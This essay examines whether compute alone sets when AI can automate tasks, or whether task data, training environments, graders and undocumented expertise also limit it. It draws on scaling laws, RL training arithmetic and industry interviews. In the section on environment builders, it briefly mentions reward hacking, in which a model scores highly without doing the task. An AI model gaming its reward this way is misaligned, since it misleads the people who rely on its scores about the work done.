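# Data, Feedback Environments and Tacit Knowledge as Limits on Automating Tasks

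## The threshold assumption and the inputs it leaves out

Artificial intelligence automates a task when a computer system can do it in place of a person. Most current forecasts of automation are based on large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train these models by running them on huge quantities of text and other records and adjusting the parameters step by step to improve the output. Training takes enormous amounts of computing power, or "compute". According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020.

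Several prominent forecasts of automation treat compute as the input that determines when AI can do a job, because models have become more capable as compute has grown and because forecasters can project chip sales and budgets more easily than inventions. A model may also need examples of the particular work, somewhere to practise it, a way to tell good results from bad, and know-how that only experienced staff have. If one of these is missing, people may still have to do the task, however much compute a developer buys.

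### Effective compute and the ranking of tasks

Researchers measure compute in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. A raw count of FLOP leaves out improvements in training methods, which get more from every operation. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its economic model of AI automation, cites studies in which the raw compute needed for a fixed benchmark score halved every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute includes these improvements by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the training algorithms, which forecasters measure relative to a base year, often 2020. If current methods need a tenth of the FLOP that 2020 methods needed for the same result, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP counts as 10²⁸ effective FLOP.

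*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a forecast for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), centres on this measure. It asks how long the world would take to get from AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. In the framework, every task has a compute threshold, the amount of effective compute at which a model becomes able to do it, so all cognitive tasks can be placed in a single ranking by the compute needed to automate them. Davidson's best guess is that AI could do 20 per cent of tasks at 10³² effective FLOP and 100 per cent at 10³⁶, which is 10,000 times as much.

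The percentages refer to economic value. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Cognitive" covers any work a person could do remotely plus the brain's contribution to physical work, so it includes diagnosing a leak as a plumber but not turning the wrench.

Davidson presents the size of the gap as very uncertain, and the evidence for it is indirect. OpenAI's GPT-3 had a training run about 300 times as big as GPT-2's. From a feel for both models, Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size would cross the gap, which implies about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and animals pointed to about two. Davidson chose four as a judgement between these estimates and thought anything from one to eight plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model, was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ physical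 FLOP. Five years of algorithmic progress at the rates above would turn that into roughly 7 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP, and Davidson's first mark is between 2,000 and 15,000 times higher. At fivefold growth a year, later runs close that distance quickly.

Epoch AI wrote the same idea as a formula for the share of tasks, *f*, that AI can automate:

*f*(*C*) = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × log(*C* / *C*₀) / log(*T* / *C*₀), for *C* between *C*₀ and *T*

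*C* is the effective compute of the largest training run, with an allowance for compute used when the model runs. *T* is the amount needed for full automation, *C*₀ the amount at which automation starts to spread, and *f*₀ the share of tasks already automated by then. Because the formula is logarithmic, every tenfold increase in *C* adds the same share of tasks. With Davidson's two figures, 40 per cent of tasks are automated at 10³³ effective FLOP, 60 per cent at 10³⁴ and 80 per cent at 10³⁵. The formula uses no other information about tasks. Epoch AI stated the premise on the launch page for *GATE* (2025): "any task ultimately becomes automatable once sufficient compute and innovations accumulate".

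The premise has a respectable record. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, traces it back to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, whose predictions from around 2000 have held up well compared with those of their contemporaries. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do all cognitive work. With newer figures for compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI adds that few factors predict progress at scale as well as compute adjusted for algorithms.

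However, that record comes from years in which developers increased data and compute together. Under the scaling rule that Davidson uses, a developer who doubles a model's size also doubles the number of training examples, which quadruples the compute. The historical curves therefore show what compute achieves alongside a growing supply of general text, and are weak evidence about a task for which nobody has any records.

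### What "readily" assumes

Davidson's threshold requires more than a successful demonstration. A model counts as able to do a task only if it can do so "readily", meaning that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and change their workflows, and could finish within one year if they made it a priority. Davidson does not count a task if people would first have to do a lot of restructuring or a lot of work to prepare suitable inputs.

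The clause sensibly excludes results that work only in the laboratory, but it also builds a large assumption into the definition. For insurance claims, the threshold is the amount of compute at which all the leftover work (connecting the model to the insurer's software, collecting examples, writing checks, learning the company's own rules) fits into a year and pays for itself. Davidson's framework gives every cognitive task a finite threshold, the highest at about 10³⁶. It therefore assumes that the leftover work for each task is either short enough already or becomes so with more compute.

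The second possibility is often realistic, since a more capable model can handle messier inputs and needs fewer examples. But if the remaining work takes three years because the outcomes take that long to appear, no amount of compute can shorten the wait. Such a task has no compute threshold on Davidson's definition, and the formula cannot represent it.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* lists several reasons why one task might need more compute than another, including the supply of demonstrations and human feedback, and how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. The framework represents these differences in FLOP, so a task with poor data needs more compute, but enough compute still automates it. Davidson also treats integration problems as affecting the thresholds. Half-automating a job is awkward, Davidson argues, so firms may get little from AI until it can do nearly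 all of the job, which is a reason to expect a narrower gap between the first thresholds and the last. Davidson acknowledges that the model omits data and environments as inputs, and lengthened the final forecast partly to allow for the work of gathering data.

### How a model acquires a skill

Developers have several ways to get a model to do something new, and each draws on different supplies.

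Pretraining comes first and usually uses the most data. The model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of general text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of ordinary reasoning. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as several thousand customer letters with good replies, to adapt it to that kind of work.

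Reinforcement learning does not need example answers to copy. The model attempts a task in a software environment, a test or judge scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. The model can discover methods that no example contained, but only if someone has built the environment and the scoring.

The last route involves no training. Someone gives the model documents at the time of use, such as a staff manual along with a question about leave. The model's parameters do not change, so it can use the text for that task but will not have it for the next one unless someone saves the material and supplies it again.

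In practice developers mix these phases, and Epoch AI uses this to justify a simplification in *GATE*. *GATE* adds the compute from all training phases into one running total, so a FLOP spent on web pages counts the same as a FLOP spent practising a company's bookkeeping.

### Four other inputs, and a pile of invoices

An invented example illustrates the missing inputs. A building-supplies wholesaler receives about 2,000 supplier invoices a month. Before closing its books at month end, it has to reconcile them by matching each one to its order and delivery, then posting the amount to the right account. Accounting software matches about 1,900 by rule. The other 100 go to two employees who know why they do not match, though nobody has written the reasons down. One haulier bills freight a month late. A timber merchant invoices in cubic metres for goods that the warehouse counts in boards. A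 third supplier always charges 2 per cent over the order price, and the employees pay it because a director agreed a rebate by telephone years ago, which arrives every December.

A lack of general skill in AI models is unlikely to be the wholesaler's main obstacle. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and update customer records, and reports that it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

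*Task-specific data* are records of a particular kind of work, including the inputs, the actions people took and the outcomes. The company's ledger holds years of invoices and final postings, but not the calls and emails that came between them or the reasons for the postings.

An *environment* is the software, files and rules in which a model acts during reinforcement learning. The wholesaler's only accounting system is live, so a practice payment made there would be a real payment.

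A *grader* scores an attempt; it can be a program, a model or a person. Checking that the books balance, the obvious choice, would not catch freight recorded in the wrong account. An angry supplier or an auditor could judge the work better, but only months later. The two employees could too, but they are busy at month end.

The fourth input is *access to undocumented expertise*, or tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down or cannot write down. The two employees could dictate the rule about freight in a minute, but they might find it much harder to explain why they stop at one invoice in a stack and phone the supplier.

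### Ten times the compute

Compute is the bottleneck on automating a task if ten times as much effective compute would make the task automatable with the same data, environment, grader and access to people. If it would not, the developer should look for another bottleneck. Ten is a convenient factor because it amounts to about a year of progress at the frontier. Physical training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year by Epoch AI's count, and better algorithms add another 0.2 to 0.4, based on how quickly they halve the compute needed.

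The tenfold increase includes compute that a developer uses to generate practice material and compute that lets the model reason for longer over each invoice. Epoch AI estimates that a ten- to hundredfold increase in compute at the time of use can substitute for a tenfold increase in training compute, though only up to a point. A "no" applies only to the tenfold increase, since ten thousand times the compute might still be enough to automate the task.

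At the wholesaler, whether extra compute helps depends on the exception. It probably helps with smudged scans and with long sequences of steps in the accounting software. It may also help with the timber, because a stronger model could work out the conversion from cubic metres to boards from several years of postings. It would not help with the telephone rebate, because an overcharge that the employees tolerate for a good reason looks the same in the ledger as one they missed, and a model with ten times the training would still have only that ledger. One sentence from either employee, supplied at the time of use, would settle the matter with almost no extra compute.

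An afternoon with the two employees would capture much of what they know, and a defender of the threshold view can fairly reply that this fits within the year Davidson allows. But the next wholesaler has different exceptions and needs its own afternoon, and an afternoon may not be enough to draw out an employee's instinct for suspicious invoices.

Tests on real work show a similar shortfall. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standard they expect of human work. The models had to gather the context themselves. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch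 AI's general index of capabilities, and none met the standard for an employee. One research organisation's work is a narrow sample, and an average score does not show whether a model lacked the skill or lacked facts any colleague would have known. To find out, the testers would have to give the same model everything a colleague would know and mark its work again.

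## Why extra compute cannot replace missing information

More compute can give a model a skill it lacks, but it cannot supply a missing fact, such as the wholesaler's telephone rebate. Suppose a second wholesaler has identical records, but nobody there agreed to the extra 2 per cent and the supplier is overcharging. A model's advice depends on its training, the records it is given and some randomness in its wording. The training and records are the same for both firms, so apart from chance they get the same advice, and it is wrong for one of them however much compute went into the model.

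Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality. Let *X* be the fact, *Y* everything the model has had access to, and *Z* anything a computer works out from *Y* alone. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the records carry no information about the fact, no calculation on the records does either. A perfect reasoner could only go by the odds. If seven in ten such overcharges turn out to be agreed ones, it would answer "probably agreed" every time and be wrong in three cases out of ten.

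The condition is strict, since most facts leave some trace, and even the telephone rebate may leave one. If the supplier's December payment goes through the ledger, a strong model might connect it to the year's invoices, because it comes to about 2 per cent of their total. But the model could not work out that the director rang again last week to end the arrangement. Similarly, a model can use a patient's age, weight and kidney function to estimate how fast they will clear a drug, because thousands of other patients' records show the pattern. But if the patient stopped taking the tablets on Monday and told nobody, the record would look the same as if they had continued. A blood test might reveal the change, but only by adding new information.

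Records do contain patterns that hold across many cases, and a better model can learn these from fewer examples. For example, the timber merchant invoices in cubic metres. A board 25 millimetres thick, 100 millimetres wide and 4 metres long has a volume of 0.01 cubic metres, so a cubic metre is 100 boards. A model that has learned standard timber sizes from general text needs one invoice and its delivery note to confirm the ratio. A model without that background might need dozens of pairs, and would convert incorrectly when the merchant switched to longer boards. Here the compute spent on general training replaces records from the wholesaler.

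A model with an email account could also ask the director, but it would then be getting the missing information from someone else, and would depend on the director replying.

### Model size and data in a scaling law

Developers have measured how far a bigger model can make up for a shortage of text. In the classic study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then fitted a formula to the final loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token.

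*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵃ + *B* / *D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

*E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because some of the text cannot be predicted from what came before it. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. A pattern like the timber ratio belongs to the third term, which shrinks as the model trains on more examples. The first mention of a patient's blood group in a record belongs mostly to *E*, because even an ideal predictor could do little better than guess from how common each group is. A fact that nobody has written down is in none of the terms, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts existing text.

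Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens, cannot get more, and keeps enlarging the model. A training run takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens processed in training.

| Parameters (*N*) | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.354 | 0.651 | 2.695 |
| 10 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.162 | 0.651 | 2.503 |
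| 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.074 | 0.651 | 2.415 |
| 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.034 | 0.651 | 2.375 |
| no limit | no limit | 0 | 0.651 | 2.341 |

With the text fixed, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than half as much as the previous one, and no model's loss falls below 2.341, which is *E* plus the data term. Training the 10-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text lowers its loss to 2.193, better than any model size can reach on the original text, and uses a tenth of the compute of the trillion-parameter run.

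Hoffmann and colleagues ran a version of this comparison with real models. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute budget, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Later work kept the 2022 paper's main recommendation, that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, but changed the numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the original data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got exponents of 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for data. With the new data exponent, ten times the data removes 57 per cent of the data term instead of 48 per cent. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points from the original chart. It found the same central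 value of 0.50 for the recommended growth rate of model size, but with more than forty times the uncertainty the 2022 paper had stated. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted both exponents at 0.353 on a different collection of web text. Its constants put the floor in the example at 2.31, though losses on different text are not strictly comparable.

Extrapolation is a more serious problem for the table. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the runs it was fitted to well but predicts larger runs badly, with errors that grow with the gap in compute. The model in the trillion-parameter row is about sixty times the size of the largest model in the 2022 experiments, so the table illustrates the mechanism but is a poor guide to the exact loss. The formula also assumes that each token goes through the model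 about once. A developer who is short of text can run it through again or have a model write more, so extra compute may bring some gain that the table leaves out.

The formula gives little information about any particular task. *D* counts every token alike, so ten times the text might contain no more insurance claims than before. The loss is also an average over all tokens. If claims handling makes up one token in a million, a model could halve its loss on claims and the average would change only in the sixth decimal place. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same balance between size and data when they trained only on computer code, of which they had plenty. This suggests that the rule holds for different kinds of text, at least when data is abundant.

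### What carries over from other tasks

One objection is that general models can handle tasks they were not trained for. For example, a model can write a good letter to a landlord about a lease clause it has never seen. On this view, most of what a job requires is common to many jobs, so data from one kind of work help with others. As developers train models on more kinds of work, the information a model lacks for each new task would shrink to a few facts that the user can type in. Extra compute still could not replace those facts, but the need for them would hardly slow automation.

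The objection depends on how much training on some tasks improves performance on others, and on how far this transfer reaches. Researchers ran many experiments on this in 2026, mostly with reinforcement learning, and some of the results are encouraging. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, with a program checking each one. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems not used in the training, rose from 83 to 88 per cent. Training it only to imitate worked examples left the score at 82, so the gain seems to have come from practice with the checker. In *CodeScaler* (2026), a model trained only to judge computer code outscored a general-purpose judge at rating mathematical answers (79.9 against 75.0) and chat replies (83.0 against 80.6).

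Training transfers less well to problems that are less like those used in training. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model in artificially generated environments. The model gained 0.56 on the study's own scale on new problems from the training families, and 0.63 on unfamiliar optimisation problems. It gained only 0.24 on problems with a different decision structure and 0.16 on problems that restricted its ability to probe. The model also improved on tests that shared nothing with the training environments. Its plan quality on a travel-planning benchmark rose from 0.700 to 0.794, and its average result in a simulated shop was 3.4 times that of the untrained model, over five runs each.

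Other teams found smaller gains. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), models with 3 and 7 billion parameters improved by an average of 3.32 and 3.44 points in environments they had not trained in, much less than in familiar ones, and in some cases they got worse. *SEAL* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on one set of software tools changed scores on unfamiliar tools by about one point. Its proposed method did 2.2 to 4.3 times better, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on simulated retail customer service from 16.67 to 26.32 per cent. Those results come from single runs with 400 training examples, and the smallest model's web search score stayed near zero.

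Transfer between subjects can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on four kinds of problem. Its mathematics improved whichever kind it practised, but its logic and puzzle scores barely changed unless it practised logic or puzzles. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Practice on mathematics helped with code, but practice on code did little for mathematics. The paper attributes this partly to tests of code being a noisier signal, since a program with a bug can pass a short list of tests.

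*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which two open models, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, received identical mathematical training. Both got better at mathematics, but their scores on many other subjects moved in opposite directions, which suggests that transfer to other subjects is hard to predict.

Most of these models are small, so the experiments cannot show whether transfer would grow if a developer trained a frontier model in thousands of environments at once. People who build models do not expect a hard limit on transfer. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which AI excels at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment and disappoints elsewhere. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises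 in practice.

Even on the optimistic reading, only a way of working carries over. *SEAL* describes a method that corrects, for example, the habit of changing something in a system without first checking its current state. Checking first, and good habits like it, will help a model with the wholesaler's invoices. But a large gain on GSM8K is no evidence that transfer can supply the information missing from the wholesaler's ledger, because a GSM8K problem contains every number needed to solve it.

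### Whether progress follows data and checkable answers

If data and checkable answers limit automation, progress should have been fastest where both are plentiful. Mathematics fits this pattern. Its literature is large and public, and a computer can verify many answers, as Epoch AI's *AI in math* points out. FrontierMath is a set of 300 research-level problems that can take experts hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score rose from 2 per cent at the start of 2025 to 40.7 per cent at the end. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd gives 94 per cent by September 2026. Epoch AI also found that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up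 from 4 per cent in April.

AI companies' own research is a useful contrast because it has plenty of compute and skilled staff to help the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models. Both figures cover one company's agents over the same eleven weeks, so a difference in available compute is an unlikely reason for the gap. Davidson's framework would give the two kinds of task different compute thresholds, which describes the gap without explaining it.

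Data and ease of checking only partly explain the agents' results. OpenAI presumably has logs from many training runs, and failed runs soon become obvious. But serving code isn't hard to check either, since an engineer can run it, time it and compare its outputs with those of the old version. If only ease of checking mattered, the agents should have done better. Perhaps the code depends on details of OpenAI's servers that nobody wrote down, in which case the agents lacked necessary information, but the published figures don't include reasons for the failures.

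Task length could also explain the gap in success between monitoring and serving tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, so doubling the length cut the success rate by about a quarter. At that rate, length would account for the whole gap if serving tasks were about 18 times as long as monitoring tasks. That is conceivable if monitoring tasks are mostly ten-minute checks and serving tasks are three-hour projects. But length cannot fully explain differences across domains, since FrontierMath problems take people a long time and models now solve nearly all of them.

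More mundane explanations are also possible. Most training runs are uneventful most of the time, so an agent that reports no problem will often be right. Researchers also choose what to hand over, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed between March and October. Over those months, success in the four-to-eight-hour band rose from 13 to 35 per cent. If the rise reflects capability, agents are also improving quickly at messy engineering work, which then differs from mathematics more in the level of performance than in the direction of change.

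Measurement may also exaggerate the pattern. A benchmark needs answers that somebody can score, so the fields with the most visible progress will tend to be the checkable ones, whether or not checkability caused the progress. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) similarly criticizes forecasts of AI research for relying on trends that are easy to measure. It proposes rating over sixty research tasks separately, and it puts monitoring runs in a different group from keeping model-serving reliable.

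*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that helps to separate missing information from missing skill. In this test, InnovationEval, Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked for a new training technique. They compared the results with the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Sol's technique achieved at most 15 per cent of the published gain after adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

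Owen and Bye then tried the task on two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had apparently memorised details of the paper. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 began to build it but gave up after several bad results. In a separate run, Fable 5 had the full text. None of them matched the original score. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out both remain bottlenecks. The models had the key information and a numerical score to aim at, so on this task they seem to have lacked skill rather than information, and more training compute might well fix that.

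*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both submissions, in part because the agents had poor judgement about what counts as publishable. Two papers are a very small sample, but this gap between engineering and judgement is what we would expect if checkable answers matter, because code that fails to run produces an error message and a weak research contribution does not.

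## How reinforcement-learning environments train a model

Before a model can practise a task by reinforcement learning, a developer has to supply a starting state, a set of actions the model may take, a prompt that describes the task, and a grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in this industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, call the prompt and grader the task and the rest the environment, but say that people in the industry use both words loosely.

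### A code repository and a copied business application

Developers make many programming environments from bugs that people have already fixed. The starting state is a repository, which is a project's code and its history of changes, restored to the version just before the fix. The prompt describes the bug, and the model can edit files and run commands. The grader is a set of tests, small programs that run parts of the code and check the output. Some tests fail because of the bug and should pass once the model has fixed it. Others already pass and must keep passing, so a fix that breaks something else earns no reward.

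Most past code repairs make poor training tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe, in the SemiAnalysis research firm's article *RL Environments and RL for Science*, how a public project called SWE-rebench filtered 450,000 proposed code changes. It kept changes that the repositories' owners had accepted and that came with tests and a clear description of the problem. A language model wrote installation instructions for each one, and software then ran the tests with and without the human repair. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5 per cent of the proposed changes.

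An environment for a business application takes more work to build. To train a model on the wholesaler's invoices, engineers would build a copy of the live accounting system and fill its database with invented suppliers, orders and deliveries. The model can click and type, and software carries out each action in the copy and returns the result. The task might be to post this month's freight invoices to the right account. The grader then checks the database to see whether the model did so.

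Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, builds similar copies of professional software for its own models (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026). Its graders also check for changes to unrelated files and records. Every attempt runs in isolation and starts from the same state, because leftovers from one attempt could change the score of the next.

*UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on models that operate graphical software, gives the minimum requirement for such a task as a pair of equations:

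*R*(*E*₀) = 0 and *R*(*E*\*) = 1

*R* is the grader, *E*₀ the starting state and *E*\* a reference state in which the task is complete. A grader that breaks the first equation rewards a model for doing nothing, and one that breaks the second rejects correct work. But the equations test the grader on only these two states, so a grader that accepts the reference solution and rejects every other correct one can still satisfy both.

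### One training step

A common training method compares several attempts at the same task. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the task several times, and the attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. The grader scores each attempt. The training software then works out each attempt's advantage, which shows how far it did better or worse than the group:

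advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task, the number Xiaomi uses, and 4 of them pass. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.43. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a fail. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Xiaomi does this for 1,568 tasks at a time, so a single step covers about 25,000 attempts and 3 billion tokens.

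If all 16 attempts pass, each score equals the average of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all 16 fail. In both cases the parameters do not change, although the attempts used as much compute as any others. Xiaomi's software discards such groups before training. They can be very common. In an experiment in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), they made up 85 per cent of groups at the worst point of training.

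Groups with both passes and failures also vary in usefulness. Eight passes and eight failures make 64 pairs of a passing and a failing attempt to compare, while one pass and 15 failures make only 15. This is one reason Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, aimed for a pass rate of about 50 per cent, though he treats the argument as an intuition and relies on experiments for evidence. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) adds that an update is noisy when successes are rare, because it often rests on a single passing attempt. Training then reinforces everything in that attempt, including mistakes that happened not to affect the result.

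*DRIFT* (2026) turns this into a working rule by treating a task as suitably difficult if at least 80 per cent of its groups of attempts would contain both passes and failures. For groups of 16, that means a pass rate between about 10 and 90 per cent.

### How far more attempts help

A developer can use more compute to make more attempts. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one pass in *n* attempts is

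1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model passes a task 2 per cent of the time, it has a 73 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. At a pass rate of 0.1 per cent, that chance is only 6 per cent, and 640 attempts raise it to 47 per cent.

| Pass rate | 64 attempts | 640 attempts | 6,400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 47% | 99.8% |
| 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |
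| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More compute helps when success is rare, but the number of attempts needed rises quickly as the pass rate falls. At a pass rate of 0.001 per cent, a developer needs about 69,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing one success. More attempts do not help if the pass rate is exactly zero, which can happen because the prompt refers to a file missing from the environment or the tests reject every reasonable solution.

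When a model fails every attempt at a task, the developer cannot tell from the failures alone whether the task is very hard or broken. A founder told Barber and Denain that a task nobody passes may be infeasible unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. Reflection AI, which develops models with freely downloadable weights, describes a simpler rule in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). When building tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, it drops any that a strong model fails to solve within a set number of attempts. Reflection AI acknowledges that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible, so the rule probably also removes some of the hardest sound tasks.

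A model that lacks necessary information can still pass some attempts by guessing. For example, the grader in a copy of the wholesaler's accounting system might count accepting the supplier's extra 2 per cent as correct. The model would query the charge in some attempts and accept it in others, and training would reinforce accepting it. Through the grader, the model would learn to act in line with the director's telephone agreement, but it would then tend to accept the same charge at the second wholesaler, where nobody agreed to it.

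Data can sometimes help a model learn when extra attempts cannot. Beliaev gave small models the opening part of a correct solution to a hard mathematics problem and let them finish it. He adjusted the length of the opening during training to keep the pass rate near 50 per cent, and stopped providing it before training ended. For the same training compute, a model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 2.1 times as many unseen problems as one trained with ordinary GRPO, and a model with 1.7 billion solved 1.6 times as many. The method needs a worked solution to every problem. A stronger model had written the solutions Beliaev used, which came with the dataset. In a field where no model can yet do the work, people would have to supply them.

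### What buyers and builders report

Barber and Denain drew on 18 people from frontier AI developers, newer laboratories and the start-ups that sell environments. They spoke to nine and received written answers from the other nine, and four more people checked their findings. They quote the interviewees by role, not name. Start-ups have a commercial interest in describing good environments as scarce, but researchers on the buying side made similar complaints.

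Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, which fits the arithmetic above. They also wanted tasks of varied difficulty. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent, because the model may start to pass some of the hardest tasks once it has learned from the easier ones. A developer might retire a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent. A researcher added that tasks should draw on common skills, so that practice on one helps with the next. An environment therefore suits a particular model, and this year's model may learn very little from tasks that suited last year's.

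The interviewees worried most often about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. They also complained about faulty copies of software. One researcher at an AI laboratory said vendors commonly have AI write website clones without much care, and that many of the clones are useless.

Bugs in an environment can teach a model the wrong thing. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, draws on experience of reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. In one example, a copy of a sales database returns records several minutes old when busy. The model acts sensibly on them, gets a low score, and learns to send generic emails and avoid the sales records. If the environment causes more than 5 per cent of attempts to fail, Auriel W advises developers to fix it before blaming the model.

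Even carefully built environments can contain errors. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of repository repairs, and that a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. It also reports that Chinese developers have begun to test whether the data they buy improves their models, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data are poor.

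The people Barber and Denain interviewed saw quality control as a bigger limit on growth than a shortage of experts. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling the "number one bottleneck" and said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage. A researcher described having to motivate contractors and make sure they do not simply have a language model write the tasks. Another founder's revenue depended on how fast the company could produce tasks of the required standard, usually priced at $200 to $2,000 each.

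### Tasks per environment

According to Barber and Denain, one copy of an office application may support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often supports only one. Engineers have to rebuild a spreadsheet program's menus, formulas and file handling before a model can do anything in it, but each new task then needs only a new prompt, a new grader and perhaps a different workbook. A code repository already exists and takes little work to set up, but each repair task starts from a different point in its history, with its own software versions and tests, so developers package each one separately. Most mathematics problems need no environment because the model only has to write an answer.

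The ratio is partly a choice. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a project that installs one version of a repository and has a model introduce new bugs into it. Each bug becomes a task. Reflection has a model remove a whole feature from working software, and the task is to rebuild it.

A builder of office environments may gain more from connecting the copies of the email, calendar and accounting services than from writing another hundred tasks for one of them. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office work, cites an experiment that held the model, the training procedure and the number of examples constant. Training in environments with a single service led to a 12.83 per cent success rate on a test of business workflows, while training in environments that combined several services led to 33.33 per cent.

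### Longer tasks

Interviewees expected demand to move towards tasks that take many steps across several programs. These are harder to build, partly because the chance of failure grows with each step. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes 37 per cent of 100-step tasks but only 0.7 per cent of 500-step tasks, which is below the pass rate interviewees wanted.

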